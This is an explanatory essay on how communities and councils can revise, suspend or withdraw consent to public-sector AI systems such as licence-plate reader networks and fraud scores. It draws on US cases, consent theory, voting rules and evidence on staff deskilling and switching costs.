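# Revising or Withdrawing Consent to AI Systems Already in Public Use

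## What counts as the terms of an AI system's deployment

An automated decision system ("the system") is any software, including AI, that public bodies use to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. Dutch tax officials used one to estimate which families receiving childcare benefit were likely to be committing fraud. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect see a computed risk score before they decide whether to investigate. Police departments run licence-plate readers, cameras with software that reads the plates of passing vehicles and stores the time and place in a searchable database. New York City gave business owners a chatbot that answered questions about city rules. It sometimes advised them to break the law, and in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani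 to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026).

British public bodies hold more than 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, according to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group. A system is embedded once staff, budgets, data flows or other services come to depend on it, and anyone who then wants different terms has to get them from an agency that already relies on it.

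### The parties and the terms

The supplier is the company that sells or runs the system. The agency is the department that uses it. An elected body, such as a city council or a state legislature, can grant authorisation, which formally permits the system's use. The affected community is the people the system acts on or whose data it uses, whether or not they chose it.

Digital Government Hub's *AI Governance Handbook*, a template that American agencies can adapt, shows roughly how these parties interact. A department proposes a purchase and fills in an impact assessment form, and the supplier completes a fact sheet on the system's data and performance. The agency's chief AI officer reviews both, and a high-risk project may go to the council, which has final authority. Members of the public, including the people affected, can comment, and some sit on an advisory group, but they have no vote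 because the template keeps decisions inside the agency.

Terms of deployment are the conditions under which a public body allows a system to operate. They have six parts, which two American licence-plate-reader programmes illustrate. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* lists rules that its police follow. Mountain View, California, ran its cameras from August 2024 until February 2026 (San José Spotlight, 2026).

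| Part | What it settles | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The tasks for which staff may use the system | Raleigh: police investigations |
| Scope | Where the system runs and what it covers | Raleigh: public roads only; vehicles and plates, with no video or audio monitoring of individuals |
| Data use | What the system stores, for how long, and who may search it | Raleigh: authorised users only; deletion after 30 days unless an investigation needs the data |
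| Safeguards | Checks on the people who use it | Raleigh: a documented justification for every search, and regular audits |
| Duration | How long the permission lasts | Mountain View: a pilot programme |
| Exit conditions | Who may stop the system, and what then happens to equipment, data and money | Mountain View: cameras on lease from the supplier, so the city did not own what it later wanted to take down |

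Exit conditions are much easier to settle before a purchase than afterward. On the handbook's assessment form, staff identify who has the authority to stop or limit the system and explain how the service would continue without it.

The terms of a deployment can come from statute, a contract, an agency's own policy or the software's settings, and these may not agree. Terms can also exist without any public act setting them. Bridgewater, Virginia, a town of 6,600 people, has five plate-reading cameras, but WHRO's *One sleepy Virginia town. Nearly 7 million hits on its surveillance network* (2025) reports finding no mention of the technology in the town's meeting minutes from 2022 to 2025. The cameras still had a storage period and a list of outsiders who could search the data, and residents never had a chance to accept or refuse either.

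### How a network of licence-plate readers works

Many of the recent American disputes over terms concern plate readers. A roadside camera photographs every vehicle that passes, and an algorithm finds the plate in the image and converts it into text. Each record holds the images, the plate number and state, features such as colour and make, and the date, time and camera location, according to the *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) of Flock Safety, by far the largest supplier. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) cites a crowdsourced map that showed more than 137,000 plate readers in the United States in late August 2026, over 80% of them Flock's. No federal law deals specifically with police use of plate readers, which leaves the terms to states, cities and suppliers.

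The software then compares each plate with "hot lists", databases of vehicles that the police are looking for, and alerts an officer when it finds a match. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley (2026), writes that the system filters out low-confidence readings before it sends alerts, and that an officer should confirm the plate by eye before acting. He puts the rate of human-reported errors at fewer than nine per million alerts. That counts only the mistakes somebody noticed and reported, so the real rate could be much higher.

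The database also records vehicles that match nothing, so the system is a record of where people have been as well as an alarm. Police can search it by plate, make, colour, bumper sticker or broken window. Flock deleted records after 30 days by default until August 2026, when Langley cut the default to seven days. Existing customers keep the period they already had.

Searches by other agencies have caused most of the trouble. Each customer owns the data from its cameras, and its administrator chooses who else may search them. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) lists the options: one named agency, every agency within a given radius, every agency in the state, or National Lookup, which lets participating departments across the country search for one complete plate number. The searching officer must enter a reason, and the search goes into the log of every agency whose cameras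 it covered.

A single nationwide search can leave an entry in thousands of local logs. That probably explains most of what WHRO found in Bridgewater, where more than 4,600 outside agencies searched the data from five cameras 6.9 million times in twelve months, or about 19,000 times a day. Few of the officers can have had Bridgewater in mind, so the total is a better measure of how many people could search the data than of how many were interested in Bridgewater.

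*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, examines who searched police departments' networks in Washington state, where the law restricts police help with civil immigration enforcement. It describes three ways federal agencies gained access. In "front door" access, a department shares its network directly, as at least eight did with the US Border Patrol in 2025. In "back door" access, an agency searches a network without the owner's explicit authorisation, and the logs of at least ten police departments contained Border Patrol searches of this kind. In a "side door" search, a local officer with legitimate access runs the query for a federal agency.

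The researchers could not establish whether the back-door searches came from access that Flock had granted or from departments that had turned on National Lookup. Flock replied in FOX 13 Seattle's *UW report states federal immigration agencies accessing WA police cams* that no back door exists and that every customer has complete control over sharing. In a notice to California agencies, however, the company acknowledged that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities there and that clearer guidance and stronger safeguards would have helped. Even if Flock is right about the back door, a department's sharing settings can differ from its written policy.

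In Mountain View, California, the software for the city's license plate cameras ran on different terms from those the council had approved. City policy required other California agencies to get permission and sign an agreement before searching the city's data, according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). But a "statewide lookup" setting was on from August 2024 until police discovered it in January 2026. Over roughly a year, more than 250 unapproved agencies ran about 600,000 searches. One click could switch the setting on or off, and Flock, the camera vendor, could not tell police how it had come on because the relevant logs did not exist when the city installed the cameras, according to Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026).

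### Opting out, renegotiating, suspending, withdrawing

An individual who opts out of a system removes only themselves and leaves its terms unchanged. Flock has offered residents of neighbourhoods that use its cameras the option to have their own vehicle removed from all footage, according to Flock Safety's *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet*, but the cameras go on recording everyone else. Many public systems lack even this option. For example, a driver has no practical way to avoid being recorded by a police camera on a main road. The handbook treats the inability to opt out as one of two main factors in judging how risky a system is, along with the severity of the harm it could do.

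Renegotiation means changing the terms while the system stays in use, often without any bargaining. In June 2025 the police chief of Charlottesville, Virginia, told the city council that his department would stop sharing its plate data with outside agencies (Information Charlottesville, *Flock cameras in Virginia have been used for immigration enforcement*, 2025). The next month a state law took effect that banned sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies and capped storage at 21 days, while the readers stayed legal. This changed Bridgewater's terms without any local decision. Suppliers can also change the terms. Flock's August 2026 update lets a city choose the offences for which outsiders may search its cameras, and by the end of the year it requires all police customers to enter a case code for each search, except in emergencies.

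A suspension stops the system but leaves the permission in place. On 2 February 2026, Mountain View's police chief told residents in *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield* (2026) that he was turning off every camera until the council gave further direction. The contract continued, and he had no authority to cancel it without the council, according to a comment in KTVU's *Mountain View joins growing list of cities dumping Flock Safety cameras*.

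Withdrawing consent ends the permission, so use must stop. Mountain View's council withdrew its consent on 24 February, when it voted unanimously to terminate its contract with Flock Safety for automated license plate readers (ALPR), as the city announced in *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). But a city can end a contract and still use the system. One councilmember, Chris Clark, raised the possibility of letting police search Flock's database after the city's own cameras were gone. Residents' journeys through town would no longer have been added to the system, but their police would have kept using data about everybody else. His colleagues rejected the idea.

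Press counts tend to count these acts together. More than 50 American agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or deactivated their cameras between January and mid-August 2026, according to a tracker kept by the campaign group DeFlock and cited in Associated Press' *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026). A town that rejects a contract has withdrawn nothing, because it never gave permission, and a town that suspends one may switch the cameras back on. The DeFlock total is therefore an upper limit on how many of its cases were withdrawals. Withdrawals also happen well beyond policing, and researchers have catalogued 61 automated systems that public bodies cancelled.

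### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Arrangements for changing or ending a system range from a contract clause to a scheduled council vote. Four questions make them comparable.

A scheduled date, an event or a petition from residents can prompt a review of a deployed system. In San Diego, a local law brings surveillance technology back before the council on a schedule. In Mountain View, an audit by the police and an investigation by a local newspaper exposed the statewide setting, which might otherwise still be on. The handbook also allows a supplier's product update as grounds for a new review. Residents can petition only if they know that the system exists, and one Bridgewater woman whose bedroom window is less than 50 feet from a camera did not know what it was.

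The terms of a deployment include who decides about it. Being consulted does not count as deciding, which rules out most advisory groups. Different people can hold different powers, as in Mountain View, where the police chief could suspend the deployment but only the council could withdraw it. Suppliers also decide more than they tend to admit. Langley wrote in 2025 that data sharing was a local matter, "Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Fourteen months later, his company made optional safeguards compulsory for all its police customers.

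The terms of a deployment include who must prove what. Thin evidence counts against a system if the agency has to justify keeping it, but protects the system if residents have to prove harm. Mountain View's police credited the cameras with helping in 87 commercial burglary cases and 65 car burglaries. This is evidence that officers used the cameras, but it doesn't show how many of those cases they would have solved anyway. Critics have more trouble getting evidence because the agency and the supplier hold the records. Five Washington cities refused to give the university's researchers their logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs were not public records because staff had never reviewed them. Virginia's 2025 law, which tightened the terms for drivers, also shields such logs from public disclosure, so residents will find it harder to check whether police are following the new terms.

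The last question is the default, meaning what happens to the system if nobody takes a decision. Suppose two towns have the same cameras and seven-member councils with identical opinions. On the night of the vote, one member of each council is away and the rest split three to three. In the first town, permission runs until the council votes to end it, so the cameras stay. In the second, permission lapses unless the council votes to renew it, so the cameras go. Canfield's suspension changed the default in Mountain View in much the same way. Before 2 February, the cameras would have kept running if the council did nothing, and after it they would have stayed off.

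## Whether a community can give consent to an AI system, and take it back

Mountain View's council ended permission for the city's plate readers, but most of the drivers whose plates the cameras recorded had never given permission. Saying that a community gave or withdrew consent compares it to an individual, such as a patient agreeing to surgery, and the comparison is only partly accurate.

### Why individual consent fails in a public service

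Valid consent is informed, voluntary and revocable. A surgical patient, for example, must understand what the surgeon will do, have a reasonable alternative, and be able to change her mind before the operation. Consent to public AI systems tends to meet none of these conditions.

People often do not know that a system is being used to judge them, and they cannot consent to a system they don't know about. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, add that disclosure would only partly help, because a model may combine millions of interdependent features and many people could not follow even a good explanation. People also have few alternatives. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and a school that admits pupils without an algorithm may be too far away. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face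 systems they never accepted.

Revoking consent is no easier than giving it. A claimant who refuses a fraud check usually loses the benefit, and a driver cannot undo searches that police have already run. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Clicks to Consensus* that nobody could notify and ask everyone who passes a camera in a public place. Individual consent to these cameras is therefore impossible from the start. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can justify only low-stakes systems. New York's chatbot might have qualified, since a business owner could ignore it and ask an official.

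### The argument for collective consent

Defenders of collective consent can put their case in four premises:

1. Power over people needs their agreement.
2. People cannot leave a public service, so staying in it does not show that they agree.
3. A collective authorisation can stand in for each person's agreement.
4. That authorisation justifies the system only while the community can revoke it.

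Power over people requires their agreement. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that even if you would manage a friend's money better than she does, you are not entitled to take over her finances. By the same reasoning, a system's accuracy does not settle who is entitled to use it on people.

Many philosophers doubt that power needs agreement. *Obligation, political* (Simmons, 2019) describes theories that base a citizen's obligations on the benefits governments supply, membership of a community or the moral quality of its institutions. On such views, a fair and useful fraud score may need nobody's consent. The welfare agency can also say that parliament has already given it the power to investigate fraud. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing legitimate powers need no second approval, but they argue that automation often creates a new power. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk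 score, gained influence over who stays in jail before trial, which had been for the state to decide. The premise that power needs agreement therefore holds in a narrower form. An agency needs fresh agreement to let a supplier's model choose whom to suspect, but not to put its paper forms online.

**People cannot leave.** John Locke held in 1690 that merely being within a government's territory amounts to tacit consent to its rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts David Hume's reply that this is like saying a man consents to a ship captain's authority even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

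*Consent by Residence* (Puryear, 2019) defends Locke's side. Puryear describes a port terminal in Barbados where a sign warned that anyone entering was consenting to a search. He wanted only to get into town, but he knew the rule and walked in, so in his view he consented without intending to. He also thinks ignorance is no excuse for someone who could reasonably have been expected to know, but he concedes that without the sign he would have had a valid complaint. Bridgewater's plate readers resemble the terminal without the sign because they were absent from the town's minutes, so even a generous theory of tacit consent would not show that residents consented to them.

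Raleigh publishes its rules, so people there would be better placed to know what they are consenting to, and the dispute would be about whether they consent freely. Puryear's answer relies on the view that a person can act freely even when she could not have done otherwise. That view is a weak basis for saying that a claimant who needs the rent money agreed to a fraud score, whatever its merits as an account of free will. *Lecture I* (2024) makes a similar point about online platforms, where leaving is too burdensome for most people for staying to count as consent.

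**A collective authorisation can stand in for individual consent.** Some philosophers count voting as consent, and Peter Steinberger would also count calling the police or using a public library, but this stretches the word a long way. A resident may have voted for the losing candidate, or for a winner who never mentioned cameras. Children, many immigrants and drivers from the next town have no vote.

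A council vote may therefore be a reasonable substitute for consent, though it is not consent itself. Stone and Mittelstadt defend democratic authorisation because it gives each person equal influence over a decision that will bind them all. This requires free elections, candidates with clear policies and ways to contest representatives' decisions. It does not require residents to settle technical details, just as a parliament can license insurers without setting premiums. Because people have unequal money and time, authorisation comes in degrees, and a vote after a poorly advertised meeting carries less weight than one after real public argument.

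David Estlund, another philosopher, argues that a refusal to consent is void when refusing would be wrong. A child-protection agency could use this argument to claim that it is wrong to refuse scrutiny that saves children. Even if that is right, it establishes only a duty to accept child protection, and the agency would still have to show that protection depends on this particular software.

Kyi and colleagues propose a "consent assembly", which comes closer to consent than a council does. A randomly selected panel that mirrors the population hears from companies and independent experts, then accepts a use of data, accepts it with conditions or rejects it. A new panel meets when the technology or the law changes. The proposal is speculative design, so nobody yet knows whether agencies would obey such a panel.

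In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) argue that the consent of the governed is a continuing process that must last as long as the governing body holds power, so citizens need a way to revoke it. One objection is that some agreements are meant to bind. A borrower cannot revoke a loan, and a supplier that has installed equipment expects payment.

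Puryear distinguishes consent, which gives someone authority to act, from a promise, which creates an obligation. A council that buys a system does both, giving the agency permission to use it on residents and promising the supplier money. It can withdraw the permission and still owe the money, so the supplier's claim to payment is no reason to keep scoring people.

The voting rule for revoking consent matters as much as the right to revoke it. Kyi and colleagues suggest that an assembly forward only recommendations, for or against a system, that at least 75% of its members support. Suppose 60 members of a 100-member assembly want to end a system already in use. Under this rule, the assembly would recommend nothing and the system would stay. If 75 votes were instead required to continue the system, its 40 supporters would be too few and it would end.

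### A fraud score for one resident in twenty

Imagine a town of 100,000 people where 5,000 receive benefits, 200 of them fraudulently. The council plans to give each claimant a fraud score. The score would flag 500 people, 120 of them correctly, so 380 honest people would have their payments frozen while officials investigate. If each detected fraud is worth £2,000, the town would recover £240,000, or £2.40 per resident. All 5,000 claimants object to the score, and all 95,000 other residents approve of it.

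Counting votes cannot help the claimants, because 95% support passes any threshold a council is likely to set. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for deciding which options a society should consent to, and one of these rules gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all rank more than a share 1 − *s* of the available options above it. The claimants are 5% of the town, so to block the score they must all prefer more than 95% of the options to it.

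| Rule | Situation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by a majority, or by 75% | 95% approve | The score goes ahead |
| Proportional veto | Two options, score or no score. Claimants prefer half of the options to the score | The score goes ahead |
| Proportional veto | 21 options, with the score last for every claimant. They prefer 20 of 21, or 95.2% | Claimants block it |
| Separate vote of claimants | None approve | Claimants block it |

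A yes-or-no ballot gives the claimants no veto. To have any power, they need a long list of alternatives, such as random checks, a score that cannot freeze payments or more staff. The agency that writes the list can still defeat them by replacing one of the milder options with a harsher score that stops payments permanently. The claimants will rank that score last and block it. They then rank only 19 of the 21 options, or 90.5%, above the original score, so it goes ahead.

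Real claimants would not all agree. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked 987 Americans and 1,462 Britons whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide benefit claims. The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. On a scale from 0 to 100, claimants were on average about six points less willing than other people to use the AI, a consistent but modest gap. If 2,000 of the town's 5,000 claimants accepted the score, the other 3,000, who make up 3% of the town, could block it only if there were at least 34 options.

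The surveys are stronger evidence against leaving the decision to sympathetic outsiders. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid people for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views fairly accurately. In the British study, knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits did not measurably improve non-claimants' guesses.

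The claimants could vote separately, and Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups with distinct concerns. But an absolute veto for the people affected by a rule would be hard to generalise, because taxpayers could then block audits and drivers could block speed cameras. A better solution is to give claimants power over the terms, for example by letting them require an official to check each case before payments stop. The other 95,000 could also ask whether they would accept the same score, with the same error rate, on their tax returns.

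### What a town owes to those who want the system kept

Some people will be worse off when a system ends. Claimants may wait longer for decisions, and burglary victims may see fewer arrests. Their best argument for keeping the system is the principle of fair play, which holds that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear a fair share of its burdens. On this principle, if everyone gains from catching fraud, claimants should accept being checked.

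According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, requires a scheme to provide benefits that are worth the effort and that people can be presumed to want, and to distribute benefits and burdens fairly. The imaginary town fails the last condition, because 5% of residents carry the whole burden of being scored. The people who gain are owed a hearing, an equal say, and notice before a service changes. They can reasonably insist that the agency keep detecting fraud or answering claims quickly, but this gives them no right to a particular piece of software.

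### Free, prior and informed consent

International law recognises a form of collective consent for Indigenous peoples. Under the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2007, a state must consult a people in good faith, through its own representative institutions, to obtain its free, prior and informed consent. Article 19 applies this duty to laws and administrative measures that may affect Indigenous peoples, and article 32 applies it to projects on their lands or affecting their resources. "Free" means without coercion, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means after an adequate account of the likely effects. An AI system that scores welfare claims would plausibly count as an administrative measure, and a camera network on Indigenous land as a project.

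Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. Governments that deny it stress the words "in order to obtain", which describe an aim. Articles 10 and 29 are stricter, since they forbid relocation and the storage of hazardous materials on Indigenous land without consent. Supporters of a veto reply that consent means little if a people cannot withhold it, and that the Declaration also recognises their right to self-determination. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples, rejected a general veto but argued that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without agreement. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2017 that the country's constitutional duty to consult gives Indigenous groups no veto.

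Whether the need for consent continues after approval is also unsettled. Both articles focus on the time before a decision, and neither addresses withdrawal. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization advised in its 2016 manual that a community may withdraw consent at any stage. Developers can object that nobody would finance a mine if permission could be withdrawn after the money was spent. That objection is weaker for software, which an agency can usually switch off at less cost than closing a mine. A new model or a new use of the data could also reasonably count as a new measure that needs fresh consent.

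The model does not transfer easily to other communities. An Indigenous people has its own institutions through which it can refuse, and a right to self-determination that supports them. Welfare claimants and families under investigation seldom have either, so someone must first create a body that can speak for them.

### What the official record left out in three American cases

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examine what happens to people's objections when no such body exists. They read 22 documents: eight about child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, seven about facial recognition in Detroit and seven about surveillance rules in Oakland, California. These include contracts, evaluations, ordinances and at least one community document per case. For each document, they asked who speaks in it, how it describes the public's input, how it justifies the decision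 and where the public's words appear. They then looked for claims in community sources or public testimony that the matching official documents omitted.

Researchers found a pattern they call the "legibility trap", in which an agency decides in advance how it will record participation, for example as a number of meetings or a set of coded comments. Complaints about details fit those categories, but a demand not to use the system at all does not. The agency can then truthfully say it consulted the community.

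Allegheny County began using the screening tool in August 2016, after a four-year process that the county described as a model of responsible governance. According to a county document, officials sought the community's views at various meetings, including six specifically about the project. But the process evaluation identifies the outside participants as caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which families scored by the tool appear as participants. When people at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data, presenters answered that it used only data the county already held.

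Researchers who interviewed affected families had recorded a deeper objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. Pandey and Saxena did not find this objection in any official document, even as one that officials had considered and rejected. The county's ethics review mainly examined whether the tool was accurate. A later evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities, which also matter. In one independent analysis, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, and staff reduced it to 9% using their own judgement. But neither figure resolves the families' objection about poverty.

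Detroit's police began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract signed without public input or council approval. Opponents organised for years, and at a council meeting in September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty testified that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. The council extended the contract. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference that others could outweigh.

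A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a council vote before police acquired new surveillance technology, but it let police skip approval in "exigent circumstances", which they could define themselves. Petty, who said she was "beyond exhausted", called the exception a predictable slippery slope. The paper treats that exhaustion as a harm in itself, caused by asking people to testify repeatedly without answering them.

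Oakland did better. Its Privacy Advisory Commission, set up in 2016 after a campaign against a surveillance centre at the port, reviews surveillance technology before the council may approve it (a later section covers how such ordinances work). Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions for this partial success:

- The law gave the city a binding way to refuse before any particular system came up for discussion.
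- The reviewing body was independent of the police department.
- The city had to show that benefits outweighed costs, so residents did not have to prove harm.
- Police had to account for their use of the technology every year.

Campaigners outside the institutions concerned won all four. But a lawsuit alleged that police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had asked for. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue the documents.

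The study makes a good case that official records can count participation while omitting the objection that matters most. Its evidence on causes is thinner. All four conditions appear together in one successful city, Oakland, along with experienced organisers and legal expertise, so these cases don't show which of these factors were necessary there. The study also measures success mainly by the powers written into law, and does not show that Oakland's residents ended up under less surveillance than Detroit's. Its source for Petty's testimony is a WDET radio report, which is weak evidence of what the council's own records left out.

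Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases for their differences, an accepted method for studying a mechanism, but all three are American places with organised opposition. They acknowledge that they have not tested the argument elsewhere. They say that one well-designed consultation that held an agency to account without outside legal authority would disprove it, and they found none in the literature they reviewed.

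### Reports from people already living with a system

Dai and colleagues address the same problem after deployment. They argue that most work on "democratic AI" concerns how developers design a system and neglects what the public can do once it is running. They propose that people affected by a particular system report bad experiences to an administrator, which could be the supplier, the agency or an outside body. The administrator combines the reports, looks for patterns and acts when it finds one.

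American vaccine monitoring works this way. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and analysis of the combined reports later showed that the raised risk was concentrated in younger men. The US consumer finance regulator, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that its complaint database has prompted. In the imaginary town, one frozen payment would look like a clerical error, but 60 from the same housing estate would suggest a fault in the score.

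One weakness of counting complaints, as the proposal acknowledges, is that some groups report less than others. Claimants who fear losing their benefits may stay silent, and people who do not know that a score exists cannot report it. The proposal also risks the trap that Pandey and Saxena describe. A form that asks what went wrong suits an honest claimant whose payment stopped, but it does little for a parent who objects to being scored at all, because the tool may be working as its designers intended. Any form should therefore let people say that the system ought to end.

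Reports also have no power on their own. Dai and colleagues note that a supplier that runs its own reporting scheme can ignore the results, while an outside body can apply legal or media pressure but cannot change the system. Mushkani's (2026) design for city governments, in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, ties reports to decisions. A cluster of complaints that points to systematic harm triggers a pause, a standing panel of participants can recommend changes, and officials must decide at set points whether to renew, revise or end the system. He developed the design from two projects with community organisations in Montréal, neither of which tested whether a city would honour the pause.

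## Why an AI system becomes harder to remove over time

A council can accept every complaint about a system and still keep it, because ending it may cost far more than refusing it at the start would have. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described this problem, known as the control dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but know too little about its effects to justify a change. Later they know the effects, but by then "control has become costly and slow".

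Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his advice. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of correcting it if it proves mistaken. When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little money. He also wanted people to keep alternatives available and to continue scrutinising a technology after it became entrenched. But he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people could influence the decision.

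Early ignorance about AI systems is partly a choice. Outside agencies searched Mountain View's license plate data without approval for more than a year. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), a set of letters, attributes the delay in discovering this to nobody reading the access logs.

The easiest time to refuse an AI system can also pass before anyone notices. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) reports an interview with an official whose government had bought case-management software for welfare claims. An AI component decided which cases staff saw first, but nobody had considered AI when the purchase began, and the purchasing process had no step for going back. In another case, a city tested AI parking cameras in a historically over-policed neighbourhood, and the pilot cost too little to trigger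 the full purchasing checks.

Entrenched systems are sometimes removed. San Diego's council voted in November 2026 to remove its plate readers and camera-equipped streetlights (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*). Dependence on a system makes it harder to remove, and how much harder depends on where the dependence comes from.

### What makes a service depend on a system

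A city deciding whether to drop an AI system cannot recover the money it has already spent, so only the money it still owes should affect the decision. A long contract can increase what it owes. In March 2024, Franklin, Ohio, had 12 Flock cameras at $2,500 each a year. The City of Franklin's *Legislative Cover Memo* (2024) recommended signing a five-year contract to keep that price, rather than paying $3,000 per camera each year without the long contract. The five-year contract commits the city to $150,000, while four years at the higher price would cost $144,000. If Franklin has to pay for the whole term, the discount saves money only if the city still wants the cameras in the fifth year.

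Records can also tie an agency to a supplier. A welfare agency with twenty years of case files in a supplier's own format must pay to convert them or lose access if it leaves that supplier. An agency whose plate-reader database deletes its contents after 30 days has few records to transfer.

An AI system can become harder to remove as other services are added to it. In March 2026, Berkeley's police were proposing to add 16 fixed cameras, live feeds from private cameras, and drones to the Flock platform that already ran the city's plate readers. The city's Police Accountability Board accepted that a single platform would make police work easier, but warned that an outage, price rise or policy change at one company would then affect all four programmes at once. It also warned that leaving the platform would mean new hardware, retraining, rewritten policies and data transfer.

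Finally, the public gets used to a service. A New York business owner who could ask the city's chatbot questions at midnight may resent having to wait for office hours again. This resentment is hard to value in dollars, and it probably fades faster than the other obstacles to removal.

### Whether staff lose the skill to work without it

Staff who rely on a system may become worse at doing the job without it. The best measurements of this effect come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers often judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

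Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that, in colonoscopies done without the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before its introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The true drop plausibly lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. A change in the patients or the season could explain part of it, because the researchers compared two periods and did not assign patients at random. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

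*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill among doctors in Norway after they stopped using AI software. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, a change that chance could explain.

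These results do not rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Polish doctors were also still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians had found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

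This evidence applies only in part to public services. Software of this kind assists a doctor who stays in post, whereas a welfare agency may cut posts because a fraud score has replaced the work. The skill then leaves with the staff, and a few months' practice will not bring it back. Researchers can also count missed adenomas, because an adenoma is either there or not. How well a call screener judges a family is harder to measure, so a decline could go unnoticed for years. That judgement matters in Allegheny County, where staff used it to narrow the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced.

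An agency might try to protect its staff's skills by having them handle some cases without the system. The Polish doctors did something like this and got worse anyway, so the agency should also budget for a period of weaker performance and retraining after it removes the system.

### A worked example of the cost of leaving

Suppose a council's fraud score does $0.3m more harm than good each year, with the supplier's fee counted as a cost, and ending it would cost $1m once. If the council looks *T* years ahead, it should end the score if 0.3 × *T* is greater than 1, or when *T* exceeds three years and four months.

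If the council looks two years ahead, it keeps the score, because the $0.6m of harm is less than the $1m cost of leaving. Over five years the harm reaches $1.5m, so a council looking that far ahead stops using the score. A city that had never bought the score would refuse it however far ahead it looked, because it would lose $0.3m every year and has no leaving cost to avoid.

The two-year view is sometimes right. If the supplier will retire the product in two years, the city loses $0.6m by waiting and $1m by leaving now. But a council that reviews the score every two years, always looking two years ahead, keeps it each time, and after ten years the city has suffered $3m of harm to avoid paying $1m. A council that looks ahead only to the end of its four-year term might end the score just after an election, when it counts $1.2m of future harm, and keep it a year before the next one, when it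 counts only $0.3m.

The cost of leaving also grows. Suppose it starts at $0.1m and rises by $0.3m a year, reaching $1m after three years. A council that looks two years ahead and evaluates the score after 12 months faces a leaving cost of $0.4m and stops using it. After 24 months the cost is $0.7m, and the same council with the same evidence keeps using it. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, and it makes an early check more useful than a thorough late one.

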